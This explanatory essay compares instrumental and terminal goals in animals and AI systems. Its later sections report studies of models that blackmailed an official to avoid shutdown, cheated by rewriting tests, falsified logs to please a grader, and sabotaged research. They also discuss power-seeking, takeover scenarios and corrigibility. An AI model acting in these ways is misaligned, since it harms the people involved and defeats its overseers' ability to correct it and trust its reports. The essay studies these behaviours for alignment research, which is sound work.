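Sometimes an animal's wants change before it has any new experience of the outcome. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, slid a metal lever into a rat's cage and then squirted a solution as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although such strong salt had always tasted unpleasant to them.

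*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so laboratory animals almost never run short of it. The rats had never had a chance to learn that salt is good when sodium runs low. A stored value for the lever would have been negative, and only further experience could have raised it. The paper instead proposes that a cue's pull depends on both what the animal has learned about the cue and what its body needs at that moment.

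The lever was only a signal for salt, and gnawing it did not produce any, although the rats' response looks like that of a causal goal system that passes a new desirability back from salt to the lever. The appetite for salt was an installed drive, which didn't require the rats to know what sodium does for them. An animal can therefore respond instantly to a new need without choosing a means to satisfy it.

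Engineers could build a robot with the same property by multiplying its reward for practice by the current value of a stack. If stacks become worthless, the robot will immediately lose interest in practice, just like a robot that practises as a means. But if the engineers convince it that practising on scrap teaches it nothing, it will keep practising, because its reward for practice doesn't depend on that belief. To tell the two robots apart, an experimenter has to change both the value of the goal and the robot's belief that practice helps it reach the goal.

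### Why young animals play

A kitten's play may help it fight or hunt as an adult. But nobody can make adult fighting worthless to a kitten and see whether it stops playing, so the evidence about play is less direct. Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about brains and artificial intelligence, debated it online.

Byrnes distinguishes three reasons why most people might do something useful. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with sex. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have reasoned it out or learned it from others, which is how people who have never been to prison know to avoid it.

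Byrnes suggests five kinds of evidence for telling these motives apart. The first is behaviour in animals too young or simple to have reasoned it out. Baby mice run from an approaching bird the first time they see one, so this behaviour must be innate. The second is behaviour whose benefits, like those of play-fighting, arrive too late to be discovered by trial and error. The third is whether a trait is heritable, and the fourth is whether people persist in a behaviour where it does them no good, as when they get angry with fictional characters. The fifth is involuntary reactions and specific brain circuits. For example, laughter accompanies human play, and rats without a cerebral cortex still play with each other.

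These kinds of evidence vary in strength. Byrnes accepts that someone might keep doing something when it is useless because they learned a simple rule without its exceptions. Cannell replies that genes could influence a trait indirectly, by making one child more curious and another keener on control.

They disagree mainly about benefits that arrive late. Byrnes argues that a young animal cannot learn from experience that play-fighting will help it years later, and is unlikely to work this out. It would also have to know which skills to practise. Newborn bats constantly flap their wings before they can fly, but human babies don't flap their arms. Byrnes says he has not checked whether bats do this when raised away from other bats.

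Cannell thinks a general drive is enough. In his view, animals seek information and empowerment (the capacity to influence what happens next) as stand-ins for benefits too distant to predict. Simulated agents that try to keep their options open can learn to balance poles and walk. Bats and babies could share this drive and still move differently, because a bat's long arms suit flapping and a baby's short arms suit flailing.

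Cannell also describes a dog and a cat he lives with. At first the cat chased the dog about as often as the dog chased it. After the cat lost most of their wrestling matches, it began to run for safety or to ambush the dog from places it could easily escape from. Cannell attributes this to the cat's dislike of being pinned down, which leaves it with few options.

Byrnes replies that this explains how the cat plays once a game has begun, but not why it joins in when it could stay on the couch. Which things increase an animal's control depends on where it will be later. Lock picks may be useful in a city but a burden on a mountain, and a newborn knows far less about its future than someone packing for a trip. To explain play by a drive for control, one has to show that the animal somehow represents playing as a source of control, not just that playing is one.

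Byrnes has the stronger case about why play begins. The rats without a cortex suggest that an animal doesn't need elaborate planning to want to play, and a general drive for control doesn't obviously explain special signals such as a dog's play bow. Cannell is more convincing about how play develops, since his cat would have had no specific instinct for dealing with that particular dog. Byrnes agrees that animals learn much of their skill at play-fighting, and Cannell suspects that some of that skill is innate.

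The two accounts disagree more about how general the drive is than about whether it exists. Cannell's drive for control is also innate, and a kitten that acts on it need not predict that it will become a better fighter. On either account, the kitten's play is not an instrumental goal pursued for the sake of adult skill, although a move within a game, such as jumping onto a table, may be a means of escape. The experiments with levers and chains show that animals can pursue means, but they give no reason to think that young animals play because they foresee the benefits.

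### A key that opens nothing

Artificial agents are easier to test, because an experimenter can make a means useless and leave everything else unchanged. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a text map of an entire small grid and moved one square at a time toward a goal square.

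In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to fetch a key first. In another, there was a key but no door, so the key was useless. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

| Result | Key needed for a door | Key but no door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |

When the key was no longer useful, the agent usually left it alone, as expected if it wanted the key only for the door. But it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. These moves made up only about 2% of all its moves, and some would have led toward the key by chance, since about half the directions available from a typical square bring an agent closer to any given object.

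A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, while an agent with no preference between the routes would have done so about half the time. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the task in the prompt competes with associations from training, where keys often go with progress in games. If so, the agent was drawn to the key by association, like the AI that would flash its monitor because flashes had come with thunder. The agent may also have been confused. Because the prompt explained what keys and doors do, it may sometimes have assumed that a key must matter, or overlooked the absence of a door. In that case it wanted the key only as a means and was wrong that the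 key would help it reach its goal.

The third version can't settle this, because taking the key there required no extra effort. An agent might take it just in case, or because a slight association decides between otherwise equal options. The 17% is better evidence of a pull that can outweigh efficiency, but it isn't evidence of a terminal goal. An experimenter could tell the agent plainly that the key opens nothing and then place it progressively farther from the route. A confused agent should stop fetching the key as soon as it understands, while an agent that wanted keys for themselves should keep fetching it until the detour became too long.

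### Reading an agent's map and plans

An agent may also go the wrong way because it is mistaken about where things are. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly, depending on grid size. It generally placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but showed walls only imprecisely.

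The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% matched. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the map had been accurate. More than half of the agent's mistakes were therefore consistent with pursuing the assigned goal on a faulty map, though someone who saw only the moves might have thought the agent lacked interest in the goal.

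Probes could also predict what the agent would do next. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for a random guess. However, it predicted sequences of five or more moves better before the reasoning than after. The model apparently begins with a rough plan and then concentrates on the next step.

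These experiments used grids without keys, so they don't show whether the agent represented a useless key as something to reach. A readable map also doesn't prove that the agent uses it. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the agent's choice of move only when they replaced activity in every layer at once. Even a plan that clearly included the key wouldn't show whether the agent wanted it as a means or an end, because plans include both.

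### Formal tests for instrumental goals

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if it would no longer need to act that way once something else guaranteed the outcome. Suppose the engineers give the stacking robot an 80% success rate from the start, whether or not it practises. With 100 attempts, stacking at once yields 80 stacks, while practising first still yields 48. A robot that practised to become skilful will therefore skip the practice and start stacking.

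But a robot that also received 0.5 for each practice attempt would go straight to work too, because a real attempt would now earn 0.8 on average. The guarantee shows that skill was one of its reasons to practise, but not that it was the only one. Making stacks worthless would reveal the other reason, because this robot would then practise for ever.

To apply the definition, an experimenter must also know what the agent believes about cause and effect. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) that an observer can infer less about an agent's goals when the agent's model of the world differs from the real one. For example, a robot that practises on useless scrap may value practice for its own sake, or it may believe that working on the scrap helps it reach another goal. An experimenter who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal,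 but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always makes the best choice and applies its goal perfectly in new settings. Language models are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

Another formal approach, by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), measures how well a proposed utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. For the stacking robot with 100 attempts, the utility functions "stacks" and "stacks plus half a point for each practice attempt" predict exactly the same behaviour, so better measurement cannot distinguish them unless someone varies the conditions.

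*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varies twelve features of a language model's environment and estimates how each affects the model's tendency to do things nobody has authorised. Six of the features are strategic, and the others are not. If strategic features change what a model does, its misbehaviour is more likely to be a means to a goal. The size of the effect wouldn't show what that goal is, or whether the model wants it for its own sake.

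### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In the study of OpenAI's o3 described earlier, researchers left the task alone and changed what the model believed would earn a high grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain the method with a choice of programming style. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers took two copies of a model and trained one on invented documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

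grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

A model that doesn't care about either preference should have a gap near zero. A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to side with users.

The method avoids simply telling the model what the grader wants, because a capable model may suspect a test. When the researchers tried this, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The documents also never show an AI following the grader's preference, since the model might just copy that behavior.

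The second preference is meant to prevent a different mistake. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and began using them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they had shaped themselves. A model trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than to the measurement.

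They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat by rewriting the tests for their code. The average gap in the grader's favour had risen from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned this form of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than one way to cheat.

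The researchers compared four versions of o3 from one training run. The gap grew during training when one of the two parties was the grader, but changed little when the choice was between, for example, users and OpenAI's leadership. As in the broken-promise test, the late version's willingness to falsify a log depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did.

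These two tests are strong evidence that the late version often chose honesty or dishonesty as a means to a good grade, because its behaviour changed when its beliefs about how honesty affected the grade changed. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also found that models didn't always recall what they had learned from the documents, so a small gap may mean only that the model didn't acquire the belief.

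Their test still can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants to avoid retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. One way to distinguish the two would be to apply the devaluation test to the grade, by training a copy of the model to believe that grades no longer affect what happens to it. A model that sought grades only to avoid retraining would then have no reason to please the grader.

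Researchers might also ask the model about its motives, but its answer may be another attempt to please. One person who examined such models observed that almost any question related to reward prompted long reasoning about what the questioner really wanted, and that a reader could interpret this reasoning in almost any way.

Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on what it says about its motives. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This intervention shows more than a probe can, because it changes what the model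 does. But a model would need to keep track of its grader whether it wanted approval for its own sake or for what approval brings.

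## What the difference means for safety

### Would a superintelligence want to be curious?

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind can investigate things without taking joy in discovery, and that one hope about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, overlooks this possibility. Some people expect a superintelligence to be good for humanity because it would have to be curious. They reason that a mind that refused to explore could hardly become intelligent, so a superintelligence would value novelty and want a future full of it.

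An AI that estimates the value of information, as the stacking robot did, would learn nothing extra by enjoying the search. Enjoyment would help an AI with no other reason to seek information, because it might otherwise be destroyed because it lacked some fact.

The essay compares curiosity to a drug that delights people whenever they open a car door. Drivers open car doors to go shopping, and the drug would not help them shop better. It might hinder them if they stayed in the car park opening and closing the door. Similarly, chess players who grew fond of their pawns would probably lose more games than players who protected a pawn only when that helped them win.

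Telling an AI how pleasant curiosity is wouldn't persuade it to value curiosity for its own sake. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would make fewer cubes, so it leaves itself as it is. For the same reason, a person would refuse a pill that caused an obsession with titanium cubes, even though they would want to stay obsessed once they had taken it.

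The essay illustrates what this could mean on a large scale with an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It uses up one galaxy on exploring, then stops exploring for good. That is a billionth of its resources, so exploring is worthwhile if it improves the cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. The AI also uses that galaxy to explore any technology that might help, so it loses nothing by stopping.

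Soares adds that a curious machine might be no safer. It could find humanity interesting and still have more efficient ways to satisfy its curiosity than keeping people around.

The main reply is that developers have good reason to give a weak learner a drive to explore, and that the drive may remain once the learner becomes capable. The essay concedes that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. It predicts only that these instincts would not look much like human curiosity.

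The essay also suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. Whether it would depends on whether it values exploration for its own sake. Suppose the stacking robot has 50 attempts and values each practice attempt at half a stack. It plans to practise 35 times and make about 11 stacks, for a total value of 17.5 + 10.9 = 28.4. Its engineers offer to remove its liking for practice. It would then practise 18 times and make 15 stacks, but by its present standards that is worth only 9 + 15 = 24, so it should refuse. If the robot wants only stacks, and the drive just pulls it toward the side bench, the same change gains it about four stacks, so it should accept.

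The titanium cube argument therefore implies that an AI has no reason to start caring about curiosity if it doesn't already, or to stop if it does. This refutes the claim that every superintelligence must come to love discovery, but it doesn't settle what training will produce. The experiment with keys and chests suggests that training can leave an agent pursuing a means that is no longer useful. Designers might also deliberately make an AI value curiosity, though intelligence alone wouldn't produce that value.

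### Do means come with built-in limits?

Capable AIs might be safer if they explore and improve themselves only as a means to other goals. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue that instrumental goals have limits that terminal goals lack.

Suppose someone's only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. They don't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But they have no cocoa and first have to get some. If the oven melts while they are fetching it, or they smash the eggs in their rush to the shop, they can't bake the cake. So they have to get the cocoa without spoiling the other things they need.

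The limits reach further in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef should avoid wasting any ingredient or breaking any tool. Other chefs are working toward the same success, so anyone who uses a few eggs should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are.

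Wentworth and Lorell notice that this resembles corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people understand, correct and stop it. Almost every dish requires clean plates and free counter space, so a chef who leaves these available will rarely get in the other chefs' way. An AI that left widely useful things available might likewise stay out of most people's way. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building such an AI with no terminal goal. As a first experiment, they propose training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself or other systems.

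The stacking robot's goal limits how it practises, but only narrowly. The robot won't practise so roughly that it breaks its gripper, because it needs the gripper for stacking. It has no similar reason to avoid breaking a gripper that belongs to another robot with a different job.

Max Harms, who also writes about corrigibility, objected in a comment that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that agents with a shared goal would coordinate whether it was a means or an end. Harms predicted that an AI with no terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything.

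Wentworth and Lorell replied that their AI would build such things only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would leave them easy for others to use. Harms found the idea more promising after this exchange but still doubted that fixed limits would work, because loose limits can fail to stop a clever agent and strict ones can paralyse it. A corrigible AI can ask the person in charge when it is unsure, but an AI that only tries not to get in anyone's way may have no one to ask.

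Other readers tested the idea on agents whom the chefs don't count as colleagues. Chefs who care for their kitchen do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. One reader recalled a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The other campers saw no harm because no people were nearby, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons. The argument also seems to fail in war and law enforcement, where one side succeeds by destroying the other side's means.

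One reader suggested giving an agent no terminal goal, only goals that form a loop, so that it wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. If each makes the other 90% likely and neither happens otherwise, then in a causal goal system A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its own value, which is possible only if A is worth nothing. Some goal has to supply the desirability that means inherit. If designers supply it by making the AI care about leaving other people's means intact, that is a terminal goal, though it might be easier to specify than the whole of human values.

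The cake example also compares an agent that still has something to lose with one that has finished. A baker who wanted both a cake and a working oven for their own sake would be as careful with the oven while fetching cocoa as a baker who wanted only the cake, and more careful once the cake was done. The limits on a means come from everything else the agent wants or needs, so they hold only when the agent takes those other things into account.

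### Means that suit almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts about useful resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The means he listed include surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming better at thinking, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

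Practice and gathering information both fit under the last of these. But Bostrom does not say that every agent will always want to become cleverer. Learning takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An AI with very ambitious goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, however, would have an enormous incentive to improve itself.

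Bostrom avoids calling these means "drives", the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's term for them, because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble for almost anything else they want, not because they have a drive to file.

He therefore warns against relying on instrumental motives. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. If its situation changes so that destroying humanity would yield more, its behaviour will change immediately, because it never cared about people. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, it will stop treating people as fellow chefs.

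Recent critics dispute how much of this follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue those things.
- They will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent will do anything to get it. An AI could be slightly misaligned, for instance by caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, but still be unwilling to disempower humanity to get them to drink it.

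This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe directly from usefulness, but it works only if the agent has other ends that hold it back. The robot that wants only correctly stacked parts has no scruples about theft, so it would take parts from another workshop if it could do so with little effort or risk. Most human restraint comes from caring about several things at once, and designers would have to make an AI care about those other things too.

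In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A means is convergent if such an agent would probably pursue it. For example, suppose one path lets the agent choose among three outcomes and another leads only to a fourth. If every ranking of the four is equally likely, the agent's favourite lies on the first path three times in four.

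If each path leads to two outcomes, counting outcomes doesn't help predict which path the agent will take. Tarsney proves more generally that an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't always tell which of its options offers more power. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. With that power, the agent could choose almost any outcome, probably including the one it wants.

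Tarsney argues that the tendency exists, and Thorstad denies that anyone has shown it to be catastrophic, so both can be right. Neither gives a reason to think that being instrumental makes a motive safe.

### When a means damages its end

An agent's pursuit of a means can also harm the goal it serves. Yudkowsky called this a "subgoal stomp" in 2001. In his example, people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture. To get enough computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the people who asked for the proof.

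Yudkowsky describes two ways this could happen. In one, the AI doesn't look far enough ahead to notice the harm, like someone who puts their shoes on before their socks. A simple check could catch many such mistakes. For instance, the AI could add up how many grams of matter a plan would affect and think harder about plans that affect a lot. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI clever enough to dismantle the solar system would be clever enough to see the problem, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would show up in the laboratory first.

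Alternatively, the programmers might make the proof a terminal goal. They want it as a means, so they want it only if it reaches someone who can read it, and they don't think it is worth killing billions of people for. If they give the AI the goal without its purpose, its goal won't include those conditions. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's view that a means has limits while it is pursued for the sake of its end. The short-sighted AI shows that the limits also depend on how well the agent predicts.

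*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests that place an AI model in fictional scenarios where it can achieve a goal by unethical means. In one, the model learns that an official plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models that blackmailed him often reasoned that they had a duty to serve American interests and couldn't do so once shut down. The coffee-fetching robot avoids trucks for the same reason, since it can't fetch coffee once destroyed, but these models applied that reasoning with no regard for the official. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, *Teaching Claude why*.

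The models may not have worked this out from their goals. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The result still weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence charged with curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training based on ordinary chat had been enough for models used in chat but did not carry over well to models that could act, so a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of its actual behaviour.

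### Do real minds have two kinds of goal?

The arguments so far assume that an agent's ends and means are separate. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that this describes minds well, and compares goals to genes. Plants' genes for chlorophyll almost never change, because they came first, other genes came to depend on them, and evolution can't easily replace them without breaking the rest. They have no special status beyond that, though a biologist could call them terminal and treat all the other genes as ways of passing them on. This would make good predictions, because newer genes tend to evolve in ways that help the older ones spread.

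Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. One could then describe a mind by which goals have power over others and which would be easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

In the view Ngo associates with Bostrom, a capable AI first gathers resources and later uses them to pursue the goals it started with. Ngo thinks gathering resources also changes the AI's goals. He expects the new goals to be richer than the old ones while still satisfying them, just as complex organisms still carry ancient genes.

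Several readers defended the distinction. One pointed out that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs about their results, as when someone eats spinach for their health. Another noted that many people never come to love their jobs, however long they do them, and that people sometimes love an activity for its own sake the first time they try it. Both cases should be rare if strategies generally became values.

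A third reader compared a mind to a small research charity that grows into a giant corporation and acquires new aims along the way, such as profit and beating its rivals. Organisations may usually develop this way, but if the founders could prevent the drift without giving anything up, they should. A more capable agent would be better able to prevent such drift in itself, so the distinction between instrumental and terminal motivation might fit a superintelligence better than it fits people. Ngo partly anticipated this when he said that the concept mainly describes agents who have reshaped themselves to fit it.

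In reply to another reader, Ngo argued that an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. This is more convincing for minds that can't recalculate everything and so rely on stored values and habits than for the stacking robot, which seems to be a counterexample. The robot's problem is so small that it can work out how much to practise directly from the number of stacks it expects.

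Even so, his examples show that one motive can depend only partly on a further result, which leaves the distinction between instrumental and terminal motivation intact. Suppose a programmer values an evening's coding at 30 when it helps finish a paid project and at 10 when the client has cancelled. Then two-thirds of the original motive was instrumental and one-third was not. The proportions may change over the years, and the programmer may not know them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* draws the distinction sharply, but it also describes the way human minds keep track of it as "rather ad-hoc".

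Bostrom gives a case in which people deliberately change their ends. Someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. A correct theory of human motivation has to allow for such changes. But describing this change requires the distinction between instrumental and terminal motivation, because the parent comes to value the child for its own sake.

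### Installing the behaviour or teaching the reason

A designer who wants an AI to behave in a certain way can train the behaviour directly or try to teach the AI why it matters. Yudkowsky favoured teaching the reasons, which programmers would supply by affirmation. Kutasov and colleagues compared close versions of these two methods on the scenarios that had led to blackmail.

Researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. They then repeated the training with responses that also discussed the AI's values and ethics. They produced these responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty and opposing deception,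 and removed the instructions before training.

In a third set of data, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These situations were much less like the tests, in which the AI itself had to act.

| What the model trained on | Tokens of training data | Unethical actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 22% |
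| The AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| The AI behaves well and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model that learned from advice also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests worked less reliably in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

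The advice worked mainly because of its quality. As the last step in preparing it, a Claude model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, barely lower than with no added data.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories often described a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and none was specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A smaller model trained on similar documents kept its improvement after further training by reinforcement learning.

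These results are good evidence that training on reasons can change behaviour more widely than training on examples alone, but weaker evidence about motives. All the methods in the table trained the model to imitate text, so none of them installed a drive as a bonus for exploration does. The responses with reasons may also have differed in other ways, such as care and detail. The "reasons" were explanations written for users, and the model's extended private reasoning was switched off in this part of the study.

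They also did not test whether the model behaved well because of the reasons. It may have come to value honesty for its own sake, or learned to imitate a character who explains its good behaviour. An experimenter could teach one model to keep accurate records because people rely on them, and train another only on examples of accurate records. Both models would then fill in a practice log that they know nobody will read. If only the first became careless, accuracy would have been a means for it to help the people who rely on its records.

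Curiosity that stops when the reason for it goes away keeps an agent from wasting time on pointless exploration. It can be dangerous for restraint to stop in the same way. An AI that avoids deception only because it expects deception to cause harm might deceive people after a mistaken calculation or a clever argument. An installed aversion to deception would persist whether the argument for deceiving people was good or bad.

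In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a compromise he called an ethical injunction, a rule that the AI treats as a means but follows even when it thinks it has found an exception, because it is more likely to be wrong about the exception than right. His example is that a young AI should never hide its actions from its programmers. Suppose the AI concluded in 100 cases that hiding something was justified, but was right in only 10. If each correct exception gained 1 and each mistaken one lost 5, acting on its own judgement would gain 10 and lose 450.

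The rule should lapse if the AI's judgement ever becomes good enough, but a young AI can't easily tell whether it has reached that point. If it decides that it has, something has most likely gone wrong. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed letting the AI ignore the rule only once its intelligence was well above the human level. He thought this was probably safe because an AI would not tend to overestimate itself as humans do. That assumption is harder to rely on for language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human writing.
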